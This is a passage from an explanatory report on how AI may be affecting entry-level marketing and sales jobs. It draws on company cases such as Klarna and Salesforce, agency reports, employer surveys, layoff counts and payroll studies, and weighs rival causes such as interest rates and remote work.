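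Klarna, a Swedish lender that lets shoppers pay later, shrank far more. It had 5,527 full-time employees at the end of 2022, 4,352 a year later and 3,422 at the end of 2024, according to the share-sale filing reported by Banking Dive. Klarna said its headcount in the last quarter of 2025 was 49% lower than three years earlier, which leaves roughly 2,800 people. Its revenue grew by 104% over the same period.

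Klarna cut its staff mostly by not replacing people who left, according to Entrepreneur's *Here's How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half*. In its filing, the company credited a strategic decision to cut headcount and "drive operational efficiency by leveraging AI", but didn't say how much each contributed to the fall. The count starts only a month after ChatGPT came out, so AI probably explains less of the 21% fall in 2023 than of the equally large one in 2024.

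In early 2024, Klarna cut its sales and marketing budget by 11% in one quarter and attributed 37% of the saving, or about 4 of the 11 percentage points, to AI, according to Mukherjee's *Klarna using GenAI to cut marketing costs by $10 million annually*. Wayt's *Klarna's AI Savings* reports that sales and marketing expenses fell by 16% to $161 million over the first nine months of that year. Klarna also told Campaign Asia that it used AI for 80% of its copywriting. But none of these figures can be converted into a number of marketers, because a marketing budget also pays for advertising space and outside suppliers.

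There is more direct evidence that some marketers lost their roles. CX Today's *Klarna Redeploys Staff to Customer Service* repeats what employees told Business Insider. They said Klarna told people in marketing, engineering and legal that their roles were "no longer a priority", put them in a reassignment pool and moved many to customer service. Nobody has published how many were marketers.

Klarna's retreat from AI hardly changed its number of jobs, although people often cite it as a firm that replaced its staff with AI and then regretted it. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said in September 2025 that the company had "over-indexed a little bit" on using AI to cut costs. Klarna did change course on the quality of service, but the change didn't specifically involve marketing. Business Day's *Klarna CEO admits lender went too fast on AI* (2025) counted just over two dozen vacancies,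 equal to about 1% of the workforce, and total headcount kept falling. According to Munis (2026), in *Klarna’s CEO agrees with Dario Amodei*, Siemiatkowski expected in February 2026 to have fewer than 2,000 employees by 2030, though Klarna could drop that plan.

Each version of Klarna's story suited the company at the time. While it was preparing to sell shares, falling costs made it look efficient. Klarna made the admission the day after it raised $1.37 billion from investors who, Siemiatkowski said, would be looking for growth.

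Salesforce, which sells AI agents, has also found the story useful. It writes that Klarna replaced 700 customer service employees and then changed its mind. Klarna claimed that its chatbot did the work of 700 staff, which doesn't mean it dismissed 700 people.

### Firms that hired more salespeople

Salesforce uses its own AI agents to sell its customer relationship management software. The company says its sales development representative (SDR) agent worked on more than 43,000 leads in its first year and generated $1.7 million of pipeline (the value of deals that might close) from dormant ones. Even by the vendor's own figures, that is only about $40 of potential sales per lead. In the early months, the agent answered "I don't know" to 30% of requests for details about a lead.

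The agent mostly did work that nobody had been doing. Salesforce explains that its salespeople used to follow up only one lead in four because the others scored too low to justify their time. An article in Fortune (2026) describes the agent later working through hundreds of thousands of these leads. A more recent agent, which talks to visitors on the company's website, has booked more than 60 meetings a week since April 2026. Salesforce presents it as a help to its SDR team, so the team evidently still exists. The earlier cost example assumed that a human SDR books 14 meetings a month, and at that rate it would take nearly 19 people to match this agent. But website visitors are already interested, so human SDRs who dealt with them would also book more meetings than those who send cold emails.

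Meanwhile, the human sales force grew. On an earnings call in May 2026, the chief executive, Marc Benioff, said Salesforce was expanding mostly in sales while the number of engineers stayed flat, as Burleigh (2026) reports in *As AI slashes white-collar jobs*. Salesforce's *Quarterly report 10-Q* (2026) is consistent with that, showing sales and marketing expenses up 10% from a year earlier in the three months to April, and revenue up 13%. The expenses include advertising and events as well as pay, so they are only indirect evidence of hiring.

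Benioff's explanation is less encouraging for juniors. He said agents "can qualify", which is part of an SDR's job, but the company still needs people to reach the many parts of its market. The growth figure he has given is for account executives. Salesforce hired 20% more of them in 2025, according to ITPro. A company can therefore expand its sales force while hiring fewer beginners.

Salesforce has reasons to give both halves of this account, because it does best if customers believe that AI agents work but still expect to need plenty of salespeople using its software. Its shares fell 30% in 2026, partly because investors doubted that customers with AI agents would keep paying for as many users, according to The Next Web's *29,000 Agentforce deals and a 30 per cent stock decline* (2026).

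EliseAI, which sells AI to housing and health care businesses, is a clearer case of expansion. Its sales headcount grew by 74% in a year, and it plans to double the team in the next twelve months, according to *My industry wants you to gut your sales team* (Bennaceur, 2026). EliseAI says AI tripled its account executives' productivity. Bennaceur runs Attention, which sells AI to EliseAI, but he concedes that nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from AI rather than a good product or a growing market.

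This growth doesn't rule out displacement either. Suppose EliseAI went from 100 salespeople to 174, and each now does the work of three. The same sales would once have taken 522 people. EliseAI might never have found it worthwhile to hire that many, so the other 348 jobs weren't necessarily lost. Headcount growth alone doesn't show whether AI created or displaced sales jobs. The 74% also covers the whole team, with no separate figure for juniors.

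Most vendors in Bennaceur's industry make the opposite pitch. Their best-known products are "AI SDRs", agents they advertise as substitutes for a junior salesperson. One advert he quotes reads "Replace your $90k SDR with our AI Sales Agent." Like the $150 meeting in the earlier cost example, the slogan leaves out the cost of checking the agent's work and of its mistakes.

The sales chiefs interviewed in *How the CRO job is changing in the agentic AI era* (Kulp, 2026) describe more modest uses. Their agents rank accounts, research organisation charts and prepare sellers for meetings. In a survey of 100 heads of revenue by the recruitment firm Spencer Stuart, 37 rated their capabilities as below average, and many had trouble getting their tools to work together. A buyer could test an AI SDR vendor by asking to speak to customers who renewed after a full year, and by checking whether the vendor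 employs human SDRs to sell the product.

### Fewer beginners at advertising agencies

Advertising agencies have long given junior staff training in exchange for routine work. In June 2026 the 4As, the US agencies' trade association, published a report by Bill Daddi, with the consultancy DBC, on how AI is changing this arrangement. The report draws on the views of agency chief executives, founders and heads of personnel. In *Redefining entry level agency positions*, Daddi writes that AI "may not be eliminating agency jobs yet" but is changing whom agencies hire and how those hires learn.

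MediaPost's *How Cutting Entry-Level Agency Jobs Impacts The Entire Industry* quotes Caroline Winterton, a former chief executive of the agency DDB, as saying, "We've quietly killed the apprenticeship model." She was talking about juniors learning by being around experienced colleagues, which working from home also makes harder. The report's recommendations include building mentoring into hybrid work, so AI is only part of the problem that agency leaders describe.

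The age figures are more worrying than the quotations. The share of agency staff aged 20 to 24 has fallen from just over 10% to a little over 6%, according to SmartBrief's *Redefining junior level agency positions in the Age of AI*. Total agency employment was fairly flat over those few years, so the number of workers that age must have fallen by about 40%. The article attributes some of the decline to mergers and pressure on profits, and notes that some agencies are hiring more juniors.

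Agency groups were cutting jobs for several reasons at once. MultiCultClassics (2025), a blog that reposted a trade article, describes hundreds of layoffs at WPP and Interpublic before Omnicom bought Interpublic. The large groups were also adopting AI and moving work abroad. Merged agencies that share a client need one team of coordinators instead of two, with or without AI. Executive and director jobs stayed fairly stable while junior openings shrank, but a merger, offshoring and AI could each produce that pattern.

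Some junior work has also moved from agencies to their clients. The 4As' *Does advertising still believe in its own future* reports that in 2025 or 2026, agencies hired fewer than half of the fellows from the 4As Foundation's internship program for the first time in the program's 53 years. Brands and other organisations hired the rest. But clients' marketing departments don't seem to be making up the loss, since their entry-level and associate jobs fell by 8.6% between 2024 and 2025, according to the 4As' *How to bolster marketing talent in the age of AI*.

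Individual agencies blame AI more directly. At an industry event on 24 September 2026, the owner of a small or medium-sized agency said "We haven't hired college-level grads in some time" and didn't expect to, according to Digiday's *‘Not hiring’ entry-level talent* (2026). The owner was describing both what the agency had done and what it planned to do. The speakers were anonymous, which probably made them franker but also means nobody can check the agency's headcount.

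At Catalyst, a London agency, one junior now runs five client accounts that used to need a small team, while AI does the research, first drafts and data work. The News International's *AI is quietly wiping out entry-level jobs, experts warn* (2026) reports this example but doesn't say how big the old team was or what happened to its members. If the team had three people, Catalyst would need two fewer for those accounts, but it could have moved them to new clients. Catalyst's founder, Tobias Green, warns that if AI takes the tedious tasks, juniors will learn nothing except how to instruct AI.

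Adoption alone is a poor guide to job losses. Nine in ten US agencies already use generative AI, and half use AI agents to do marketing work, according to Forrester's *Nine In 10 US Marketing Agencies Use AI To Cut Costs* (2026). Yet MediaPost cites a Forrester forecast that agencies will automate only 7.5% of their jobs by 2030. Most of those jobs would be entry-level, so the share of entry-level jobs automated would be much higher than 7.5%.

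### What employers tell surveys

Surveys cover more firms than case studies do, but their results depend heavily on the wording. The Open University's 2026 Business Barometer, for example, surveyed 1,500 British business leaders. The News International reports that 51% said AI had affected their hiring practices. That could mean hiring fewer people, asking applicants for AI skills, or using AI to sort applications.

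Nearly a fifth of the leaders said they had stopped entry-level recruitment, and the great majority of them blamed AI. This is much stronger evidence because it describes what firms had done. But the figure counts firms, not jobs, so a company that used to hire one school-leaver a year counts as much as one that hired two hundred. A pause can also be temporary. In the same survey, 45% said they used AI to help juniors finish tasks faster, and almost a quarter thought it was creating entirely new jobs.

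*Gen Z's hiring hell is real* (Fore, 2026) reports on a survey of recruiters by GMAC, the business schools' admissions council, in which one in three employers said they were replacing entry-level roles with AI. The jobs most at risk were in technology and manufacturing, so the figure is weak evidence about marketing. "Replacing" could also mean one role or a hundred. Rost and Stephany's German survey asked a clearer question, but it measured managers' plans, with 31% expecting to hire fewer entry-level workers.

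Vacancy counts don't depend on what managers expect. In Australia, a May 2026 review of 54 organisations found that only 1% of digital advertising vacancies were entry-level, according to *Agencies react to 1% entry-level hiring* (McCleery, 2026). The sector's vacancy rate was 2.4%, so there were about 240 vacancies for every 10,000 jobs, two or three of them for beginners. But only 40% of the companies were hiring anyone, and the agency group Publicis objected that it had been taking on coordinators. Firms that recruit through internships, or once a year, may also have had no junior posts open in May.

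### How a layoff becomes an AI layoff

Goldman Sachs economists Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs counted 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. The count includes any layoff that a company announces and says was due to AI, even if nobody has shown that an AI system now does the work.

This makes it easy to overcount jobs lost to AI. A struggling firm has a reason to say "we are reorganising around AI", because that sounds better to investors than "we hired too many people" or "customers are leaving". Suppose a software company with falling sales dismisses 100 people and says it is becoming "AI-first". All 100 can be counted as jobs lost to AI, even if AI has taken over the work of only ten.

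AI can also lead a company to cut jobs without taking over the work. Andy Challenger, whose firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks layoff announcements, said in April that whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, it was replacing "the money for those roles". For instance, a company that stops holding events and cuts its events team to pay for computing may truthfully cite AI as the reason.

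Such counts seem to follow what companies announce more than what AI can do. In May 2026, Challenger's firm recorded 38,579 job cuts that employers attributed to AI, about 40% of all cuts announced that month. In October it recorded 1,265, although AI models had improved since May. Market and economic conditions have since overtaken AI as the reason companies give most often for cuts in 2026.

The counts can also be far too low, because they miss vacancies that firms never advertise and teams that shrink as people leave. The 208,000 layoffs average about 5,000 a month, while Goldman estimated with its own model that AI's net effect as of June was about 11,000 fewer jobs a month in affected industries. That estimate depends on the model's assumptions, but it includes jobs that firms never created as well as jobs that people lost.

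Layoff counts are especially likely to miss the loss of entry-level jobs because turnover in those jobs is high. Klarna shed about 2,700 jobs in three years, and any that it eliminated by leaving posts unfilled don't appear in layoff counts. The counts also omit the nine SDRs whom Vercel moved to other work and the graduates whom the agency owner at the Digiday event no longer hires.

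## Reading payroll and hiring records for young workers

To estimate how many graduates are missing from entry-level jobs, researchers use records covering thousands of firms to count how many young people hold, start or leave each kind of job.

### Choosing the records

No US source is fast, detailed and complete at the same time. Each of the four main kinds has a weakness that matters for junior marketing and sales jobs.

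| Records | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll records, such as ADP's | Age and job title, every month | Only the payroll company's customers, and nobody who is self-employed |
| Household surveys, such as the Current Population Survey | Include unemployed and self-employed people | Too few young people in any one occupation |
| Government employer records, such as the Quarterly Workforce Indicators | Cover most employers, with hires and separations by age | Show the industry but not the occupation, and come out months later |
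| Online profiles and job adverts | Job title, seniority and employer | People choose what to post, and some adverts never lead to a hire |

Household surveys include few people in any one occupation and age group. A survey might reach 40 marketing specialists aged 22 to 25 one year and 35 the next, a 12.5% fall that chance alone could easily produce. Government employer records cover far more people, but they don't show which of a furniture maker's employees are sales development representatives and which build the furniture.

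Online profiles show who is a sales development representative (SDR), as long as people keep them up to date. Job adverts have become harder to interpret since AI made them easier to write. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that employers with AI tools post more jobs but have less intention of filling them.

### How the Stanford study counts young workers

Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford use payroll records from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million US workers. They include only full-time employees under 70 at firms with records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which leaves 3.5 to 5 million people a month. ADP's researchers assign more than 7,000 job titles to occupations, and the Stanford team sorts the occupations into five groups by exposure to AI.

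The groups contain equal numbers of occupations but not of workers. In a similar sample used for a Stanford Digital Economy Lab dashboard, the most exposed fifth of occupations had 38.3% of the jobs in November 2022, and the least exposed fifth had 6.4%.

Tracking the same firms throughout prevents a new ADP customer from looking like a burst of hiring. But it leaves out every firm founded after January 2021, so a graduate who becomes the first SDR at a two-year-old startup isn't counted. Brynjolfsson and colleagues get similar results when they let firms enter and leave the sample, although very few of the firms have under ten employees. The firms that stay in are also doing better than average, with total employment growing by 6.3% between November 2022 and June 2026, about twice as fast as US payroll employment overall.

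The headline figure is the 19% kept-pace gap (1 − 0.89/1.10). For every 1,000 people aged 22 to 25 who worked in the two most exposed groups in November 2022, there were about 890 in June 2026. There would have been about 1,100 if their employment had kept pace with the comparison group's, so the shortfall is about 210, or 19% of 1,100. Subtracting one growth rate from the other gives 21 percentage points from the same data, because it divides the shortfall by the original 1,000.

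By the simple comparison above, the gap widened by four points in eleven months, from 15% in July 2025 to the 19% reported in the study's August 2026 revision. Earlier versions of the study reported a relative decline for young workers in the most exposed occupations of 13% in August 2025 and 16% in November 2025. Those two figures come from a statistical model that removes changes affecting a whole firm, such as a loss of customers, so the six-point difference between 13% and 19% doesn't measure how much the gap grew.

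The simple measure requires fewer modeling choices, but it is worse at separating the effects of AI from everything else that happened to these firms. On whether AI caused the gap, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) write in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, "We cannot yet answer that question definitively."

### A large gap inside a growing workforce

The same records show no overall loss of jobs to AI. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 4% between November 2022 and June 2026, only slightly less than in the whole sample. In the two most exposed groups, employment of workers aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10%. A sales director may therefore see no sign of displacement in the office, because the experienced staff are still there.

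Total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by only about 2%. The two most exposed groups employed 57% of them in November 2022, so an 11% fall there lowered the total by about 6 percentage points, while 10% growth among the other 43% raised it by about 4. This age group holds fewer than one in ten of the sample's jobs, so national employment figures can look good while young workers' prospects in office work get worse.

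Individual occupations also differ widely from the average. Employment of young workers rose in about 30% of the most exposed occupations, compared with about 60% of the least exposed. Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports substantial declines for young software developers and customer service representatives, but employment trends hardly differed by age among stock clerks, whose work is much less exposed. Applying the 19% directly to marketing coordinators or SDRs would therefore be a mistake, because their occupations could be among the 30% where employment of young workers grew.

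Brynjolfsson and colleagues grouped US states by how much their workers use Claude. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 19% in the states with the heaviest use and fell least in the states with the lightest use. This pattern is consistent with AI reducing young workers' employment, but the states differ in many other ways, including which industries they depend on.

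### Fewer hires, not more departures

Employment can fall because firms hire fewer people or because more people leave. Suppose a company has 100 SDRs aged 22 to 25. In a typical year, 30 of them leave and another 25 turn 26, which takes them out of the age group. The company has to hire 55 young SDRs to stay at 100. If it hires only 45, the number falls by 10% although nobody has lost a job.

In the ADP data, employment of young workers in AI-exposed jobs seems to have fallen because of weaker hiring rather than more separations. Hiring and separation rates have both fallen since 2022, for all ages and at all levels of exposure. Among young workers, separations fell at least as much in highly exposed jobs as in barely exposed ones, but a gap opened in hiring. If firms had been replacing large numbers of young employees with AI, separations would probably have risen in exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson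 and colleagues also checked whether more young workers were turning 26 or switching between exposure groups, and found no meaningful change in either.

Separations include both resignations and dismissals, however, so dismissals can rise even when total separations don't. When jobs are hard to find, fewer people may resign, which can offset a rise in dismissals. Unemployment benefit claims could reveal that rise. The Stanford team cites a study of claims in California, by Hyman and colleagues, that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs.

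For someone starting out, reduced hiring can be worse than layoffs, because a laid-off sales development representative at least has a year of experience to show the next employer.

### Automating use and codified knowledge

If AI is causing the decline, the decline should be larger where AI does the work on its own than where it helps a person. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this with Anthropic's records of Claude use. For each occupation, they measured total use, the share that automated work, and the share that complemented a person's work. They then estimated how each measure was related to employment growth, holding the other two constant.

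Only automating use was clearly associated with lower employment growth among 22-to-25-year-olds. The coefficient was about −0.10 per standard deviation, a measure of how far occupations typically are from the average. This means that between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in this age group grew about 10 percentage points less in an occupation one standard deviation higher in automating use than in another that was equal on the other two measures. The difference was about 4 points for workers aged 26 to 30 and less than 1 point for those over 50. Complementary use had no clear relationship with young workers' employment, but was associated with slightly faster growth for workers over 40.

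This is some of the study's best evidence that AI plays a part, because many other explanations would not predict such a pattern. A weak economy, for example, would not obviously hit young people hardest in the jobs where Claude users hand over whole tasks. The main doubt is about the labels, because automating use is hard to distinguish from complementary use, and an SDR's emails could be labeled as either. When the researchers used later data, which include businesses that build Claude into their own software, the coefficient for young workers was still −0.08. Labeling problems would therefore have to produce a similar bias in both datasets to account for the result.

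The study also suggests why experience might protect workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues scored occupations' reliance on codified knowledge by the formal education required and the use of subjects such as mathematics and law. They scored reliance on tacit knowledge by the work experience and on-the-job training required, and by activities such as coaching people and resolving conflicts. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, while employment of mid-career and senior workers grew faster in those that rely heavily on tacit knowledge.

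The evidence on codified knowledge is fairly weak because the score depends heavily on education. Its relationship with young workers' employment is no longer statistically significant once the researchers account for how many workers in each occupation went to college. The tacit-knowledge result for experienced workers remains after the same adjustment. It suggests that a senior seller who can calm an angry customer is in a better position than a beginner who has memorized the qualifying questions, though it doesn't establish that AI is the reason.

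Pay has changed much less than employment. Among new hires aged 22 to 25, starting pay after inflation shows no obvious relationship with a job's exposure to AI. Employees who stayed with the same firm got somewhat smaller raises in exposed jobs, but this was true at every age. Firms may find it easier to leave a post empty than to offer lower pay for it.

The pay result is of little use for SDRs because ADP's figures cover base salary but not bonuses or commission, and SDRs often earn a bonus for each meeting. If prospects stopped answering emails and bonuses fell by half, ADP's figures would not show the drop.

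### Following the figures month by month

The Stanford lab and ADP now update the main results every month. Richardson reports in *Canaries Dashboard* that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs was 3% lower in July 2026 than a year earlier, the 34th month in a row with a year-over-year decline. Employment at that age was flat in the least exposed jobs. Among 26-to-30-year-olds, ADP's figures show a 2.1% fall in highly exposed jobs and a 1.8% rise in the least exposed.

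These numbers fit reasonably well with the study's. If the gap was 15% in July 2025, employment of young workers in exposed jobs was at 85% of the level it would have reached had it kept pace with the comparison group. A further 3% fall, with no change in the comparison group, would lower that to about 82% and widen the gap to about 18%. The match is only approximate because the dashboard uses a slightly different sample and may use a different cutoff between exposure groups.

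Anyone who follows the dashboard should compare the most exposed occupations with the least exposed. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab found that, over a recent twelve months, employment of young women fell by 5.4% in the most exposed occupations and by 3.6% in the least exposed, a difference of 1.8 points. Employment of young men fell by 3.1% in the most exposed occupations but grew by 1.1% in the least exposed, a difference of 4.2 points. The larger fall among women in exposed occupations therefore doesn't show that AI is affecting women more. Over the whole period since November 2022, the gap between exposed and unexposed occupations has been fairly similar for women and men, at between 5 and 6 points a year.

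### Checking the result in other records

A pattern found only among ADP's customers could be peculiar to those firms. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, looked for the same pattern in the US Census Bureau's employer records, which cover a much broader range of firms. The records don't list occupations, so Tucker ranked combinations of industry and state by exposure to AI. In the most exposed fifth, statistically adjusted employment of 22-to-24-year-olds fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it stayed stable in less exposed industries.

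That is close to Stanford's 15% for July 2025, considering how different the methods are. Tucker also finds that the decline came mainly from reduced hiring and appears across most sectors, not just technology. Hiring fell immediately after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when few firms could have had time to reorganize work around it. Some employers may have paused hiring in anticipation, but such a quick drop could also mean that something else was already reducing hiring.

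Tucker finds that the hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but attributes the recovery to shrinking employment. Suppose an industry employs 1,000 young people and hires 100 a quarter, a rate of 10%. If it cuts hiring to 85 and its young workforce shrinks to 850, the rate is back at 10%, but 15 fewer people get a job each quarter.

Household surveys show a weaker version of the same result. Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory used the Current Population Survey to calculate the share of 22-to-25-year-olds who start a new job each month. Since ChatGPT's release, the share starting jobs in highly exposed occupations has averaged 14% below its 2022 level. The share starting jobs in unexposed occupations held steady at about 2% a month, and workers over 25 saw no comparable drop.

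The 14% is barely statistically significant, and surveys often record job changes wrongly. It also refers to people starting jobs, whereas Stanford's 19% refers to people holding them. The 14% figure is useful mainly because the survey doesn't depend on ADP's customers and includes people at new and very small firms.

### Looking at firms that use AI

All these studies compare jobs or industries that AI could affect, without knowing which firms use it. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, use online résumés and job adverts to get around this. They count a US firm as an adopter once it advertises for someone to build generative AI into its operations, then compare its junior staff numbers with those of other firms. Junior employment fell at adopters relative to the other firms, mostly because adopters slowed hiring, while senior employment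 kept rising.

Their test for adoption probably works best for firms that build their own AI systems. A company that subscribes to an AI SDR service needs no specialist to install it, so the company would count as a non-adopter even if it stopped hiring human SDRs right after subscribing.

In *Generative AI and Labor Market Outcomes*, Klein Teeselink found that UK firms whose staff were more exposed to AI had cut employment, especially in junior posts. So the pattern isn't confined to the US, but the comparison again relies on exposure, not on known use of AI.

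Denmark has better information because its statistical office asks firms whether they use AI. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) matched the answers to monthly records of every wage payment. It followed firms that first used AI in 2023 and compared each firm's employment with its earlier trend. By late 2025, employment at adopters had fallen below trend by 11% more than employment at non-adopters had. Employment in exposed occupations was 25% below trend, compared with 7% in other occupations. The shortfall came from reduced hiring, not layoffs, and wages were unaffected.

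This is stronger evidence on AI than a comparison by exposure, but it isn't conclusive. A firm that expects a difficult few years may buy AI and freeze hiring for that reason, and its past growth wouldn't show that expectation. The results also aren't specific to young workers.

The Danish effect comes entirely from firms with the equivalent of fewer than 100 full-time employees, which is hard to reconcile with the Stanford study because its ADP sample leans towards larger firms. Large American firms may have cut junior hiring in ways that large Danish ones haven't, or part of the decline in the ADP data may have little to do with adopting AI. The Danish adopters that shrank also employ too few people to affect the national total. Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of the job losses in Denmark's exposed industries to AI adoption.

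### Where the missing young workers went

A young person missing from exposed jobs in the ADP data isn't necessarily out of work. A marketing graduate might write advertisements as a freelancer, join a startup outside the sample, go back to university or take a job in a shop. Payroll records from a fixed set of firms miss the first three, and they include the shop job only if the shop is in the sample.

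The shop job also adds a worker to the comparison group, which inflates the gap. Suppose half of the 10% growth in less exposed jobs came from young people who would otherwise have gone into exposed ones. Without them, the comparison group would have grown by 5%, and the gap would be 1 − 0.89/1.05, or about 15% instead of 19%. Nobody knows the true share, but even half, which is fairly large, would leave most of the gap.

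Unemployment figures are a poor way to find these people. The Current Population Survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never worked in marketing can't be counted as an unemployed marketer. Anthropic's economists found that unemployment among young workers in occupations exposed to AI was flat, but they note that slower hiring may not show up in the unemployment rate.

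One way around this is to look at all recent graduates, whatever their last job. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) does this for June, July and August 2026, using the same survey. Unemployment among recent graduates didn't jump compared with earlier summers, and it didn't rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without a degree. Including people who want a job but don't meet the official definition of unemployment added nearly two percentage points to the rate but didn't change the result.

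That is good evidence against a sudden collapse in graduate employment. It is weaker evidence about marketing or sales, because recent graduates also include nurses and teachers, and the average can hide an increase in one field.

*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, groups graduates by what they studied. For new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because more of them took jobs in lower-paying sectors. If a graduate who hoped to become a marketing coordinator takes a shop job instead, the unemployment rate doesn't change, but the graduate earns less and gets no marketing experience.

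## Ruling out other causes

Young workers fell behind in AI-exposed jobs while other changes were also affecting those jobs. In 2022, US interest rates rose steeply, technology firms stopped hiring at their pandemic pace, and remote work became permanent in many offices. ChatGPT came out that November. A rival explanation has to account for weak hiring and also for why exposed jobs did worse than others, why the gap opened among 22-to-25-year-olds and not their older colleagues, and why it was still growing in 2026.

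### How controls change the Stanford estimate

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several rival causes by comparing occupations that are alike in other respects. To control for interest rates, for example, they sorted occupations into five groups by how strongly employment had reacted to past rate changes, and took those groups into account when comparing more and less AI-exposed occupations. The table shows how much employment growth among 22-to-25-year-olds differed between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations from November 2022 to June 2026. A value of −0.179 means employment grew about 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed fifth.

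| Controls | Firms observed since 2018 (main sample) | Firms observed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.179 | −0.193 |
| Interest rates | −0.178 | −0.174 |
| Remote work | −0.152 | −0.185 |
| Education (share of graduates) | −0.091 | −0.059 |
| All three | −0.080 | −0.051 |

In the main sample, controlling for interest rates barely changes the estimate, controlling for remote work changes it slightly, and controlling for education halves it. With all three controls, the estimate is no longer statistically significant. But its margin of error is about 11 points either way, so the true difference could be anywhere from 19 points lower to 3 points higher. The data are therefore consistent both with no effect of AI exposure and with one as large as the original estimate.

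A control also works only if it measures the rival cause well, and some of these measures are rough.

### Higher interest rates

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) found that job adverts for the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, then fell sharply. They argue that employment fell later because people kept leaving and firms had stopped replacing them. They consider information, finance, and professional and technical services especially sensitive to borrowing costs. These industries employ about 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed fifth. Iscenko and Curto Millet both work for Google, which sells AI, but anyone with access to the job-advert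 data can check when the adverts peaked and fell.

They also doubt that firms could have replaced people so quickly. Almost half of the decline in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, but OpenAI didn't release the business version of ChatGPT until that August.

Unemployment benefit claims also show a change before ChatGPT's release. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) used monthly claims through October 2025 to estimate the risk of unemployment in each major occupation group. In groups exposed to AI, including business and financial operations, which covers marketing specialists, the risk began rising in early 2022, then levelled off or fell after ChatGPT's release. Once Frank and colleagues let the effect of AI exposure vary with the Federal Reserve's interest rate, they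 found no significant additional effect of exposure after ChatGPT's release.

Benefit claims don't include graduates who never found a first job, so Frank and colleagues also examined more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles. The classes of 2021 and 2022 were under-represented in the most exposed jobs compared with earlier classes, and this too began months before ChatGPT's release. They were also under-represented in well-paid jobs, which suggests the problem went beyond AI-exposed work.

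The Stanford team replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, February 2026) that AI-exposed jobs are, on average, less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for instance, is very sensitive to rates but hardly exposed to AI. Young workers in the most exposed occupations also did worse than average both where employment is sensitive to rates and where it isn't.

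This reply depends on a measure with serious limits. It comes from rate changes before 2020, mostly reflects industries that produce goods, and doesn't separate young workers from older ones. A software firm that relies on investors' money may stop hiring SDRs when rates rise, and a measure based largely on manufacturing and construction could easily miss that. The near-identical estimates of −0.179 and −0.178 are therefore weaker evidence against interest rates as the cause than they appear to be.

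The timing is better evidence against high interest rates as the main cause, because the decline in job adverts should have eased once rates stabilized and then fell. Instead, the gap kept widening through June 2026. In Texas, the Dallas Fed found that existing firms with more AI exposure had cut their job adverts by 5–6% by mid-2024 and by 8–9% by early 2026.

Interest rates explain the start of the decline better than its continuation. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford controlled for changes affecting a whole firm, the fall in young workers' employment became significant only in 2024. They accept that other factors explain at least part of the earlier fall. The 2024 date isn't precise, because estimates of this kind were sensitive to changes in data processing, as they note in their August 2026 revision.

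### The end of pandemic over-hiring

Jobs exposed to AI boomed during the pandemic, so some of the later decline may have been a return to normal. In that case, the decline should have stopped once these jobs were back at their pre-pandemic level relative to other jobs.

According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, young workers' employment in the occupations most exposed to AI rose about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The decline had erased the earlier gain by about November 2022, then continued for about another 17 points, leaving relative employment below its pre-pandemic level.

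A firm that hired too many people in 2021 might hire too few for a while afterwards. But anyone who was at least 22 in 2021 had turned 26 by June 2026, so these surplus hires are no longer counted in the 22-to-25 age group. They could still hold jobs that new graduates want, though this effect should fade as they get promoted or leave.

Technology firms had another reason to cut back in 2022, when a change to Section 174 of the US tax code made them deduct software development costs over five years instead of all at once. If cutbacks in the technology sector were the main cause of the gap, excluding the sector from the data should shrink it considerably. The Stanford estimate barely changes without computer occupations and is only slightly smaller without technology firms.

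That doesn't rule out the technology slump as a cause of fewer SDR jobs in particular, since many SDRs work for software firms.

### Remote work

Remote work makes beginners harder to supervise. A new SDR on a sales floor can overhear how a colleague answers "we already have a supplier", while one at home has to wait for a scheduled call with a manager. If remote work makes training slower and more expensive, firms have a reason to hire experienced people instead.

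*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) tested this with records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts from the US, the UK, Canada and Australia. It found that jobs suited to remote work are mostly the same ones AI could affect. When jobs are ranked by each of these traits, the correlation between the two rankings is 0.77, where 1 would mean an identical order.

When AI exposure was considered alone, the junior share of new hires fell by an additional 1.34 percentage points in an occupation one standard deviation more exposed than another. Including remote work in the same calculation reduced this to 0.41 points. The figure for remote work fell much less, from 1.69 points alone to 1.42 points with AI exposure included.

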